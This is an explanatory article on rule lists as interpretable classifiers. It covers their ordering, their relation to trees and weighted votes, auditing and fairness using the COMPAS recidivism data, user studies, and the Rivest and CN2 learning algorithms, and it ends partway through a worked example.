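# Rule lists as interpretable classifiers

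## What a rule list is and how it reaches a prediction

A rule list is a classifier made of ordered if-then rules that assigns each case to one of several outcomes. It checks the rules from the top and uses the prediction of the first one that fits the case. A final "else" covers the cases that no rule fits. Many papers use the older name "decision list", which goes back to Rivest (1987), *Learning Decision Lists*. Rule lists appeal mostly where people need to see the reason for each prediction. Bun and Fang (2026), in *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow*, name healthcare and finance as fields that use them widely.

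Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, print a short example from criminal justice. It predicts whether a person will face a new criminal charge within two years, and a search program called CORELS built it from records of offenders in Broward County, Florida:

- Rule 1: if age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict yes.
- Rule 2: else if age is 21–23 and prior offences number 2–3, predict yes.
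- Rule 3: else if prior offences number more than 3, predict yes.
- Default: else predict no.

A man of 19 with five prior offences satisfies rule 1, so the prediction is yes. He also satisfies rule 3, but that rule is never checked. A woman of 22 with one prior offence does not satisfy rule 1. She meets the age condition in rule 2 but not the condition on prior offences, and the rule requires both. She does not satisfy rule 3 either, so she reaches the end of the list, where the prediction is no.

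A *test* is a single yes-or-no check on one feature, such as "age is 18–20". The *condition* of a rule is its if-part, which is one or more tests joined by "and". Papers often call it the antecedent. A rule *captures* a case if it is the first rule in the list whose condition the case meets. Rule 1 captures the man of 19, so rule 3 does not, although he meets both conditions. The *default rule* is the final "else". It has no condition and applies to whoever is left, here the woman of 22. A *prefix* is the part of the list from the top down to some point, without the default. Rule 1 alone is a prefix of this list, and so are rules 1 and 2 together. The default usually doesn't count toward a list's length, so this list has three rules. A list can have length zero, in which case it gives everyone the same prediction.

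The *support* of a condition is the share of the training cases that it fits, and this number depends on whether one takes the condition alone or in its place in the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that 250 of 1,000 people have more than three prior offences and that 10 of those 250 are men aged 18–20. The condition of rule 3 then has a support of 25% on its own. In its place in the list the support is 24%, because rule 1 has already taken the ten young men. (Rule 2 takes none of the 250, since nobody has both 2–3 prior offences and more than three.)

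Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the conditions from the top down. Rule k captures a case exactly when c₁ to cₖ₋₁ are all false for it and cₖ is true. Conditions may therefore overlap, but each case belongs to exactly one rule or to the default. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) compares this property to the way the leaves of a decision tree divide up the cases. Each "else if" also implies that all the earlier conditions were false, so rule 3, spelled out in full, covers people with more than three prior offences who are not men of 18–20. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) notes that a list therefore implicitly models interactions between its features.

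### What the order does

In the list "if A then yes, else if B then no, else yes", a case with both A and B gets yes. Swapping the two rules changes that answer to no, but doesn't affect cases with only A, only B or neither.

More generally, two neighbouring rules can be swapped without changing any prediction if they predict the same outcome or if no case can meet both conditions. Every rule in the recidivism list predicts yes and the default predicts no, so the order of the rules does not affect the predictions. A person gets yes if at least one of the three conditions fits. Angelino and colleagues print two versions of a three-rule list for this problem that differ only in the order of the first two rules, and both versions classify everybody alike.

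A list of this sort is equivalent to a *rule set*, a collection of if-then rules with no order. Rule sets in general need a way to resolve conflicts between rules. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* mentions majority voting, possibly with more weight for more accurate rules, and notes that a prediction becomes harder to interpret when several rules apply. A rule list avoids such conflicts because only one rule determines each prediction.

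The order of the rules can change the prediction when a "no" rule comes in the middle of a list. Angelino and colleagues give an example from New York police records that predicts whether officers who stop and frisk someone will find a weapon. The rules, in order, are: suspicious object, yes; stop on transit authority property, yes; stop on housing authority property, no; stop in Manhattan, yes; otherwise, no. For a stop at a Manhattan housing project with no suspicious object, the prediction is no. If the housing authority and Manhattan rules were swapped, it would be yes.

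This list can still be turned into a rule set, but the exception has to move inside a condition: predict yes for a suspicious object, or for transit property, or for Manhattan *and not* housing property. In a longer list, each "yes" rule would have to include the negation of every "no" rule above it, so ordering the rules makes them much shorter to write. Rivest described a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, with the exceptions near the top and the broader patterns further down. The housing rule is an exception to the Manhattan rule in this sense.

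### Trees and Rivest's k-decision lists

A decision tree is a branching chart of checks. One starts at the root, follows a branch according to each answer, and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction. *Sparse Density Trees and Lists* (2015) calls a rule list a one-sided tree. At each step, the "true" branch goes straight to a prediction, and only the "false" branch leads to another check. Rivest noted that, in exchange for this simple shape, a step in a list may contain a more complicated check than a step in a tree.

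The recidivism list checks for "more than 3 prior offences" only once, in rule 3. A tree that checks one condition at a time and uses the same tests in the same order needs three copies of that check, because a person can reach rule 3 in three ways: they may be 18–20 but not male, 21–23 without two or three prior offences, or in neither age group.

The conversion in the other direction also always works. For each leaf of the tree, write one rule whose condition is the chain of answers on the path to that leaf. Take a tree that predicts yes when exactly one of A and B is true. It checks A, then B on either branch, and has four leaves, which gives:

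- if A and B, then no
- else if A and not B, then yes
- else if B and not A, then yes
- else no

Because the rules are checked in order and the first covers every case with both A and B, the second condition can be shortened to "A" and the third to "B".

Converting a deep tree this way can produce very long rules, and *Sparse Density Trees and Lists* warns that some trees become more complicated as lists. However, Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, cite Avrim Blum's result that any tree with s leaves has an equivalent list of at most s rules, each with no more than about log₂ s tests in its condition. This is possible because a tree with s leaves always has a leaf no more than log₂ s steps from the root. Making the path to that leaf the first rule, removing the leaf, and repeating with the remaining tree produces the list. A lopsided tree with 16 leaves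 may have paths of 15 checks, yet its list needs no more than four tests per rule. These shorter conditions are correct only for cases that the earlier rules have left over, so a reader cannot interpret a rule on its own.

Rivest measured lists by the length of their conditions. A *k-decision list* is a list in which each condition has at most k tests, and k-DL is the set of all yes-no functions that such lists can express. The recidivism list is a 2-decision list if one treats "age is 18–20" and the like as yes-no features. He then showed that k-DL contains several better-known families:

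- *Rule sets with at most k tests per condition* (the logician's name is k-DNF). Write each condition as a rule that predicts yes, in any order, and let the default predict no.
- *The negations of such rule sets* (k-CNF, up to a rewriting). Take the list for the rule set and flip every prediction, including the default. The conditions stay as they were, so the result is still a k-decision list.
- *Decision trees of depth k.* Each leaf that predicts yes gives a condition of at most k tests, and together these conditions form a rule set of the kind above.

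The containment is strict, and the case k = 1 can be checked by hand. A rule set with one test per condition cannot represent the list "if A then no, else if B then yes, else if C then yes, else no", because it would need a single test that guarantees a yes. B and C do not, because A may also be true, and "not A" does not, because B and C may both be false. A flipped rule set, which predicts no if any of its tests holds and yes otherwise, fails too. Each of its tests would have to guarantee a no, and only A does, so it would wrongly predict yes when A, B and C are all false.

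Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found that Rivest's argument for larger k relied on a false claim. The claim was that if t tests together guarantee a yes and none of them can be dropped, any rule set expressing the function needs a condition with at least t tests. A counterexample is "(A and B and X) or (C and D and not X)". A, B, C and D together guarantee a yes whatever X is, and none of the four can be dropped, but the function needs only three tests per condition. Rivest's result still holds because it follows from a stronger theorem that Kohavi and Benson proved.

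Later papers sometimes draw conclusions that this theorem doesn't support. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) states that rule lists are strictly more expressive than decision trees of a given size, and therefore allow more compact models. "Size" here means the depth of the tree and the number of tests in the list's longest condition, not the number of rules. A tree of depth k can have up to 2ᵏ leaves, so the theorem alone does not guarantee a short list. Whether short lists suffice for real data has to be tested by experiment.

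Rivest used yes-no features and two outcomes because he was studying Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all either true or false. The procedure for reading a list requires only that each condition be true or false for each case, so features can take other values and there can be more than two outcomes. Bun and Fang accordingly define lists over an arbitrary collection of yes-no functions, the simplest of which check a single feature.

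### A rule list as a weighted vote

A list with one test per rule can also be written as a weighted vote. Each rule whose test is true adds its fixed weight to a total if it predicts yes and subtracts it if it predicts no. The default is always counted in the same way. The prediction is yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. For the vote to match the list, the first matching rule must outweigh everything below it combined, so Klivans and Servedio use weights that double from the bottom up. With three rules, the weights are 8, 4 and 2, and the default has weight 1.

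For the list "if A then yes, else if B then no, else if C then yes, else no", the votes are +8, −4, +2 and −1, which give the following results for the eight possible cases.

| True tests | Total | Prediction | First rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 5 | yes | A |
| A, B | 8 − 4 − 1 = 3 | yes | A |
| A, C | 8 + 2 − 1 = 9 | yes | A |
| A | 8 − 1 = 7 | yes | A |
| B, C | −4 + 2 − 1 = −3 | no | B |
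| B | −4 − 1 = −5 | no | B |
| C | 2 − 1 = 1 | yes | C |
| none | −1 | no | default |

The doubling works because each weight is more than the sum of all the smaller ones, as 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Smaller weights would be enough here, since 4, 2, 2 and 1 give the same eight predictions. For long lists, however, steeply growing weights are sometimes unavoidable. The standard example, due to Richard Beigel, is a list whose predictions alternate between yes and no all the way down. Any vote on single features that reproduces it with whole-number weights needs a total weight that grows exponentially with the number of features. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022), in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*, studied how much votes on products of several features can reduce this total. With products of up to d features, a total weight of about 2 to the power n/d² is enough for any list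 on n features, and for small d Beigel's example needs essentially that much.

If a list's predictions don't alternate, the weights don't have to grow along the list. For example, if every rule predicts yes and the default predicts no, each rule can have a weight of 2 and the default a weight of 1. The recidivism list works this way if each of its three conditions is treated as a single yes-no feature. Bun and Fang give a general result, which they trace to work from the 1990s: a list with r rules whose predictions switch D times has an equivalent vote in which the narrowest win is at least on the order of 1/rᴰ of the total weight. So a long list with few switches still behaves much like an ordinary vote, and more switches make it behave less like one.

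*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) discusses CHADS₂, a point score that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Two of the smaller factors therefore count as much as an earlier stroke. By contrast, if a rule list starts with "earlier stroke", the later rules don't affect the prediction for a patient who has had one.

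### Lists that output a class and lists that output a probability

The lists so far end each rule with a class, yes or no. A rule can just as well end with a probability. Letham and colleagues illustrate this with the passengers and crew of the *Titanic*:

| Condition | Whom the rule captures | Estimated chance of survival (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| male and adult | men | 21% (19–23%) |
| else third class | women and children in third class | 44% (38–51%) |
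| else first class | women and children in first class | 96% (92–99%) |
| else | the remaining women and children | 88% (82–94%) |

Letham and colleagues compute each probability in the middle column only from the people who meet that rule's condition and none of the earlier ones. The 44% therefore excludes the men in third class, whom the first rule already covers, so it is not the survival rate of all third-class passengers.

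Choosing a cut-off turns such a list into a list of classes. At 50% the predictions become no, no, yes and yes. The first-class rule is then redundant, since the default would give the same answer, and two rules are enough. At 90% that rule is the only one that predicts survival. A list of classes has a fixed cut-off, whereas a list of probabilities lets users choose their own, and they may have reason to treat a false alarm and a missed case differently.

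Order also matters more when a rule list predicts probabilities rather than classes. Swapping the first two rules would not change any predicted class, because both predict death at the 50% cut-off, but it would change the probabilities. If the "third class" rule came first, a man in third class would get the figure for everyone in third class instead of the 21% for men, and the rule for men would cover only men in first class, second class and the crew.

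## How people use and check a rule list

A rule list is quick to apply because a prediction takes at most one pass down the list. The recidivism list contains five tests on three features (age, sex and number of prior offences). Nobody needs more than four of them, because a condition fails as soon as one of its tests fails, and nobody is both 18–20 and 21–23. The man of 19 needs two tests, neither of which involves his prior offences. A man of 40 needs three, and the woman of 22 with one prior offence needs four.

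A list of K rules with at most k tests each takes at most K × k tests per case, however many features the data set has. The order of the rules also affects how many tests a case needs. Moving "more than 3 prior offences" to the top of the recidivism list would change no prediction, but it would classify people with long records after one test, while most of them now need three or four.

COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs far more input than the three-feature list, which predicts about as accurately on the Florida records. According to Angelino and colleagues, the COMPAS survey has over 130 questions, and nobody can verify many of the answers. More inputs also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. Even the Arnold Foundation's public-safety assessment, an open score with only nine factors, has been miscalculated in serious criminal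 trials. A rule list saves much less effort when compared with a good point score. For the New York police stops, the rival score requires an officer to add at most three small whole numbers and compare the sum with a cut-off, so a rule list saves only the addition.

### Checking a list step by step

An auditor can start by reading which features the list uses, which takes seconds for the recidivism list. In one set of runs, Angelino and colleagues also included race categories among the features the search program could use, and none of the best lists used them. The COMPAS survey includes questions about money, drugs in the neighbourhood and whether a parent ever went to jail. Because the COMPAS formula is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much any answer counts.

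The next step is to count the cases each rule captures and the errors among them. The table continues the invented example of 1,000 people, 250 of whom have more than three prior offences.

| Rule | Prediction | People captured | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: men aged 18–20 | yes | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 2: aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences | yes | 40 | 15 | 38% |
| 3: more than 3 prior offences | yes | 240 | 80 | 33% |
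| Default | no | 670 | 220 | 33% |

Suppose a 19-year-old man with a clean record complains that the list wrongly predicted a new charge. Rule 1 alone produced that prediction, and it also wrongly predicted a new charge for 19 other people.

The auditor can then work out the effect of changing the rule. If rule 1 is removed, its 50 men move down the list. Ten of them have more than three prior offences, so rule 3 captures them and the prediction is still yes. The other 40 reach the default, and their prediction changes to no. If 22 of these 40 did face a new charge, the change removes 18 false alarms and adds 22 missed cases, so total errors rise from 335 to 339. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. Nobody else's prediction changes, because editing a rule can only affect the cases it captures before or after the edit. But in a weighted vote, changing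 a feature's weight shifts the total for everyone who has that feature.

These statements describe predictions on past records. Angelino and colleagues warn that their lists are not causal models and do not account for the harm from false positives and false negatives, so they do not consider the lists fit for making policy.

### The comparison by race

A list that never mentions race can still produce different error rates for different groups. Angelino and colleagues checked this on the Florida data by comparing their lists with COMPAS, counting a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge. For both models, the false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new charge for whom the model had predicted one, was much higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The false negative rate, which is the share of people with a new charge for whom the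 model had not predicted one, was higher for white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had called COMPAS racially biased in 2016 because of the same pattern.

Because the list uses only age, sex and a count of past crimes, readers can look for the source of the gap. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger and to have longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest that these differences could explain the uneven errors of both models. If more people in one group have over three prior offences, rule 3 captures more of that group, including more of those who never face a new charge.

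The two averages are limited evidence for this explanation because they cover all defendants, whereas the false positive rate concerns only people without a new charge. Each person falls under exactly one rule, so a group's false positive rate is the sum of the shares of its members without a new charge that rules 1, 2 and 3 each capture. An auditor could use this sum as a better check of how much of the gap comes from rule 3, and of how far a cut-off of, say, five prior offences would narrow it.

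The explanation also assumes that criminal records accurately reflect people's conduct. Angelino and colleagues say that their analysis does not show COMPAS to be biased as long as criminal history and age are acceptable inputs, but many critics would dispute that condition. If police charge one group more readily, that group will have more recorded past crimes and more new charges for the same conduct. Similar errors also don't prove that COMPAS works the same way as the list. Angelino and colleagues do not claim that their own lists are fair, only that people can argue about a transparent model more easily.

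### What a rule further down the list means

A reader of the recidivism list can ignore the unwritten "and none of the rules above applies", but it matters once the outcomes are mixed. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, print a list for diagnosing patients that begins as follows:

- Rule 1: if respiratory illness and smoker and age at least 50, then lung cancer.
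- Rule 2: else if at risk of depression, then depression.
- Rule 3: else if body-mass index at least 0.2 (evidently a rescaled figure) and age at least 60, then diabetes.

Rule 3 shows only two tests, for body-mass index and age, but it applies only when the rules before it fail. Its full condition has six tests: *not* (respiratory illness and smoker and age at least 50), and *not* at risk of depression, and body-mass index at least 0.2, and age at least 60. Since anyone who is 60 is also over 50, the rule covers heavier people of 60 or more who are not at risk of depression and who don't both smoke and have a respiratory illness. The complete list has six rules and a default that predicts diabetes. The default shows no condition, but it applies only if all six rules' conditions fail, and those contain ten tests in total.

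If every rule has k tests, the full condition of the rule in position j has j × k tests, including those of the rules before it, and the average over a list of K rules is k(K + 1)/2. Lakkaraju and colleagues measure rule length in this cumulative way. On their medical data, a list of 11 rules from the Bayesian method of Letham and colleagues has an average length of 8.46 tests, while their own unordered set of 12 rules has an average of 3.17. If the tests are spread evenly, 8.46 corresponds to roughly 1.4 tests per rule as printed. The list's printed rules are therefore shorter than the set's, and its higher average comes almost entirely from counting the tests of earlier rules.

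This measure suits a reader who wants to know which patients the model classes as diabetic. It is too harsh for a reader who is classifying a single patient and can ignore the earlier conditions once they have failed. In a falling rule list, estimated risks must decrease from top to bottom, so the people at highest risk are always in the first rules and are easier to find.

The rules in an unordered set also depend on one another. When two rules with different outcomes fit the same patient, Lakkaraju and colleagues use the rule that scored best on the training data, which amounts to a ranking that the reader does not see. Across their three data sets, between 14% and 22% of cases needed either this tie-break or the default.

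### Experiments with readers

Researchers have tested how well people use interpretable models, but seldom rule lists in particular. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule…*, compared how accurately, quickly and confidently people solved problems with several formats. Decision tables, which lay out the combinations of inputs in a grid, did best on all three measures.

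Lakkaraju and colleagues tested rule lists with 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either the unordered rule set or the Bayesian rule list for the medical data and answered twelve questions. Ten were true-or-false and gave incomplete information, such as whether one can be certain that a smoker with a respiratory illness has lung cancer. The other two asked students to describe in writing, based on the rules, the patients who have a given disease.

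| Task | Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Written description | Average time | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Written description | Average length | 31 words | 121 words |

The most common mistake with lists was leaving out the negations that come from earlier rules. Some students also described one disease in terms of another, for example writing that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression.

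The gap between 81% and 17% is too large to dismiss, but the experiment has some weaknesses. The times and word counts for written descriptions cover only correct answers, and there can have been only seven or eight of those for the lists. The two models also came from different learning programs, so they differed in content as well as form. For instance, the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. Neither task required students to find the prediction for a single, fully described patient, which is what a list is best suited to.

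Later work has studied that task using decision trees instead of lists. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 340 people online, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. Participants predicted the output of a small neural network that classified either mushrooms or wines from six attributes. Some learned from a tree of depth two or three that approximated the network, some from a table of weights, and some from a mixture of both. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

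With the tree in view, participants correctly predicted the network's output in 78.7% of mushroom trials and 74.8% of wine trials. From memory, they were correct in 63.9% of trials on both data sets. Participants who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without the weights in view. They scored 72.3% on wine from memory, which was better than the tree group, and 65.6% on mushrooms with the weights in view, which was worse. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference between the data sets partly to wine quality following a more linear pattern.

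Participants also had to change one attribute so that the network's answer would flip, which was harder for everybody. On the wine data, the tree group succeeded in 26.8% of trials and the weights group in 43.6%, while on the mushroom data the groups did not differ significantly. A rule list is a one-sided tree, so people would probably also need to have the list in front of them rather than rely on having learned it, though nobody in this experiment saw a list.

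People can understand several forms of model well and still prefer one over the others. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports a study of four short formulas and rules for loan and fraud decisions, none of them rule lists. Participants correctly identified the effect of a given feature in 92–100% of answers, whichever form they saw. Respondents from finance and risk preferred a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and forms that add up points in 29%. AI researchers preferred points in 72% of assessments and the directional rule in 18%. Neither group saw how accurate each form was before choosing.

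### Which facts guarantee a prediction

The rule that captured a case explains the list's prediction, but there is often a shorter explanation. Rule 1 captures the 19-year-old man with five prior offences because he is male and aged 18–20. His prior offences alone would have been enough for a yes, because the list predicts yes for anyone with more than three, whatever their age or sex.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines an *abductive explanation* of a prediction as a set of features such that every case with the same values on those features gets the same prediction. For this man, both {age, sex} and {prior offences} qualify. Both are "subset-minimal", because removing any feature from either set would lose the guarantee of a yes, but only {prior offences} is the smallest by count.

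They also define a *contrastive explanation*, a set of features that could flip the prediction if only those features changed. Here the sets are {prior offences, age} and {prior offences, sex}, so changing one feature is not enough. If the man's lawyer proved that four of his five prior offences were clerical errors, the prediction would still be yes, because rule 1 would still capture him. Someone who had looked only at {prior offences} would not expect this.

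*No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper on interpretable models, gives a more awkward example:

- if not A and not B, then no
- else if A and B and not C, then yes
- else if A and B and C and D and E, then yes
- else if A and B and not D, then yes
- else if A and B and not E, then yes
- else no

Suppose all five features are true. The third rule captures this case and uses all five, but A and B being true is enough to guarantee a yes. If C is false, the second rule gives yes. If C is true, the third rule gives yes when D and E are both true, the fourth when D is false, and the fifth when only E is false. So the rule that decided the case uses more features than the prediction depends on, and seeing this requires reasoning about all the other rules.

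For long lists this reasoning can become infeasible. Showing that some facts do not guarantee a yes requires finding a case that shares those facts but ends in a "no" rule. That case must not match any earlier rule, so each earlier rule adds a requirement that at least one of its conditions is false. Deciding whether any case can meet all these requirements at once is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every instance of it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev that computing an abductive explanation for a decision list is NP-hard, and concludes that the task is in general beyond a human decision-maker.

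Subset-minimal explanations are easier to find for trees. To check whether some facts guarantee a prediction, one crosses out every leaf whose path contradicts them and checks whether all the remaining leaves give that prediction. Starting from all the features and trying to drop each in turn gives a subset-minimal explanation after about one check per feature. This is useful because the path to a leaf can contain many tests that the prediction doesn't need. However, finding the explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard for trees too.

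Trees and lists differ here, even though each can be converted into the other, because difficulty is relative to the size of the model, and the tree equivalent to a short list can be much larger than the list. This limit comes from the if-then-else form, whichever algorithm learned the list, but it applies to long lists. Ordyniak and colleagues stress that such problems can become tractable when the model or the explanation is small, and a reader can find every explanation for the recidivism list by hand.

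### Many lists that are almost equally good

Training on a slightly different sample or set of features can produce another list that is about as accurate but classifies some people differently.

Angelino and colleagues ran their program ten times on the Florida data, leaving out a different tenth of the records each time. Seven runs produced a list equivalent or similar to one with rules for men aged 18–20, people aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences, and people with more than three prior offences. The lists from the other three runs also had a rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences therefore gets a "no" from the first list and a "yes" from the second.

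With the program restricted to age and prior offences, all ten runs gave the same list. It predicts yes for anyone with more than three prior offences, yes for anyone under 25 with two or three, and no for everyone else. Its accuracy on new cases is again comparable to that of COMPAS. But the 19-year-old man with a clean record gets no from this list, whereas he gets yes from the list with rule 1. According to Angelino and colleagues, a larger length penalty gives more stable results because it keeps lists short.

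The Rashomon set, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman, is the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. In *Exploring the Rashomon set using rule lists*, a Leiden bachelor thesis, van Keulen (2025) sampled this set on five data sets. He or she drew a random sample of the training data, used CORELS to find the best list for that sample, and repeated this 2,000 times for each of five splits of the data. The SamRuLe formula set the sample size so that, with 95% confidence, the resulting list would have an error at most 2.5% above the best possible, for example 10.25% where the best list has 10%. Lists could have up to 13 rules with one test each.

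| Data set | Average number of distinct lists in 2,001 runs |
|---|---|
| Bank | 1,771 |
| Adult | 1,654 |
| IJCNN1 | 1,583 |
| SUSY | 1,113 |
| Mushroom | 15 |

The Mushroom figure is an artefact, because the formula required more cases than the data set has and every run used the same data. The other counts are probably too low. On Bank, nearly nine runs in ten produced a new list, so more runs would presumably have found many more. Van Keulen also cut most of the data sets to 25 features to save memory, which lowers the counts further. But different lists can make the same predictions, since some differ only in the order of rules with the same outcome.

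On the SUSY dataset, the same three features filled the first three positions of the lists, always in the same order. On the Bank dataset, two features dominated the top positions, and from the fifth position on, no feature stood out. A rule near the top is thus more likely to reappear in other good lists than one near the bottom. Lists with similar accuracy can still differ in how many positive cases they find. The Bank lists were within about two percentage points of each other in accuracy, but the share of actual positive cases they caught varied by up to about 15 points.

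Equally accurate lists can use different rules, which affects what an office can claim when it explains a decision to a person. The rule that captured the person in the office's list is how the office reached its prediction, and the person can dispute the facts in that rule. Saying that the person is at high risk *because* of those facts is a much stronger claim, and an equally accurate list with other rules counts against it. To check how much a decision depends on the choice of list, the office can run the same case through several nearly equally accurate lists and send it to a human if they disagree.

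## Learning a list one rule at a time

The simplest way to learn a rule list from data is to build it from the top down. A program searches for one good rule, removes the training cases it captures, and searches again among the rest. When no further rule is worth adding, a default rule covers the remaining cases. Textbooks call this *sequential covering* or separate-and-conquer, and Fürnkranz (2012), in *Rule Learning in a Nutshell*, traces it to the AQ family of programs, which dates from 1969. The method is greedy, meaning it chooses what looks best at each step and, in its plain form, never revises earlier choices.

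Because the program removes captured cases, it learns each rule from the cases that the rule will decide. *Decision Rules* has a table of ten houses, five of them in good locations. Three of those five have a high value and two have a middling one, so "good location, then middling value" would be a poor first rule. It becomes a sensible second rule after a first rule for big houses in good locations has captured two of the high-value houses, because two of the three houses left in good locations have a middling value.

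### Rivest's algorithm

Rivest's version of 1987 works on yes-no features and sets a limit of k tests per condition:

1. If no cases remain, stop.
2. Go through the possible conditions until one fits at least one remaining case and every remaining case it fits has the same outcome. If there is none, report that no k-decision list fits the data.
3. Add a rule with that condition and that outcome to the end of the list.
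4. Remove the cases it fits and return to step 1.

With ten features and k = 2, step 2 tries only 200 conditions: 20 single tests, counting "A" and "not A" separately, and 180 pairs. This number grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of features, which is manageable for small k.

If some k-decision list makes no errors on the training data, the algorithm always finds one. Let L be such a list. At any point in the run, the first rule in L that fits a remaining case decides every remaining case it fits, because no earlier rule in L fits any of them. L makes no errors, so these cases share one outcome, and step 2 can use that rule's condition. If no rule in L fits a remaining case, L's default decides them all, so they also share one outcome. The argument holds whatever rules the algorithm chose earlier, which is why Rivest could write that choosing a particular condition "doesn't hurt".

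A perfect fit also carries over to new cases if there are enough training cases. Rivest reproduces a theorem by Blumer and colleagues for this. Let F be the number of lists the algorithm could return, ε the error rate one will accept on new cases, and δ the accepted risk of drawing an unlucky sample. It is then enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln F + ln(1/δ))

randomly drawn cases. A list with an error rate above ε gets m random cases right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, and there are at most F such lists to be fooled by. With ten features and one test per rule there are 21 conditions, counting the empty one. Each can be absent, predict yes or predict no, and they can come in any order, so F is at most 3²¹ × 21!, whose natural logarithm is about 68. For ε and δ of 5% each, about 1,430 cases suffice.

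These guarantees don't cover the length of the list. Finding the shortest list that fits the data is NP-hard, and Rivest only suggested choosing the condition that matches the most cases in step 2.

They also fail when the data contain errors or when the features don't determine the outcome. If two people have identical features and different outcomes, no list of any length gets both right, and the algorithm reports failure. One wrong label among thousands of records can cause this. If no other case has the same features as the wrongly labelled one, a large k lets the algorithm write a special rule for it, and the list then reproduces the error, which is a form of *overfitting*. Clark and Boswell give an example in *Rule Induction with CN2*. Suppose that 70% of cases belong to one class, the features carry no information, and every rule covers a single training case. The list is right on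 new cases with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, whereas always predicting the larger class would be right 70% of the time. Rivest listed learning from noisy cases as an open problem.

### CN2: accepting imperfect rules

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, allowed a rule to be wrong about some of its training cases and searched more widely for each condition. CN2 uses a *beam search*, which starts from the empty condition, adds each possible test to it in turn, and scores the results. It keeps the best few (15 in the 1989 experiments), extends each of those in the same way, and continues until nothing is left to extend. The best condition found becomes the next rule, which predicts the most common class among the cases it captures.

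Keeping several candidates helps because the condition that looks best at one step is often tied with others or leads to a worse final rule. Fürnkranz uses a table of 18 people and the cars they drive to find a rule that picks out the two owners of family cars. "Has children" is the best first test, with two owners among eight people. Adding "primary education", "married" or "male" then gives the same precision, since half of the people who fit own a family car. A program that keeps one candidate and happens to pick "primary education" ends with a rule that finds only one of the two owners. Picking "married" or "male" leads to "has children, married, male", which finds both owners and nobody else.

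CN2 originally scored conditions by *entropy*, a measure of how mixed a group is:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of class i among the cases that fit the condition, and lower entropy is better. A group with only one class scores 0. Clark and Niblett preferred entropy to the plain share of correct predictions because it can distinguish groups whose largest class has the same share. Four classes with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 1.36, while shares of 70%, 30%, 0% and 0% give 0.88. There are more ways to narrow the second group to a single class, since a test that excluded its majority class would also do so.

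A condition must also pass a significance test, which compares the class counts with what chance would produce:

LRS = 2 Σ fᵢ ln(fᵢ / eᵢ)

LRS stands for likelihood ratio statistic. The fᵢ are the observed counts in each class, and the eᵢ are the counts expected if the condition had picked the same number of cases at random. With two classes, an LRS above about 6.63 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. CN2 stops adding rules when no condition passes this test.

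On a lymph-cancer data set with 148 patients, CN2 at the 99% significance level produced an average of eight rules with 1.6 tests each and classified 82% of new cases correctly. At the 90% level, it used twice as many tests and classified 78% correctly. On data about breast cancer recurrence, it found almost nothing significant at the 99% level and was right 71% of the time, the same as always predicting one class. A tree-learning program without pruning found many patterns in the same data but was right 62% of the time.

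Even with the significance test, CN2's use of entropy can lead it to choose a less reliable rule, as Clark and Boswell show with three rules for a problem with two equally common classes. The first rule fits 1,000 cases of the first class and one of the second, the second fits five cases, all of the first class, and the third fits a single case of the first class. Entropy ranks the 1,000-case rule last because it is the only one with an exception. The significance test rejects the one-case rule, whose LRS is 1.39, but the five-case rule scores 6.93 and just passes at 99%, so CN2 would choose it over the far more reliable 1,000-case rule. At a stricter significance level, the same error would occur with a slightly larger rule.

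They replaced entropy with the *Laplace estimate* of a rule's accuracy:

(number of correct cases + 1) / (number of cases captured + number of classes)

The three rules now score 99.8%, 85.7% and 66.7%, which puts them in a sensible order. Across twelve data sets, this change raised CN2's average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but it didn't end overfitting. On the breast cancer data, the new version was right 65% of the time, still less often than the constant prediction.

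The data-mining program Orange includes CN2 and adds another optional check. According to Orange's *CN2 Rule Learner*, users can require that the last test added to a condition significantly improve on the condition without it.

### A worked example

The ten machines in this invented table either broke down within a month or didn't.

| Machine | Old | Just serviced | Runs hot | Broke down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
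| 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
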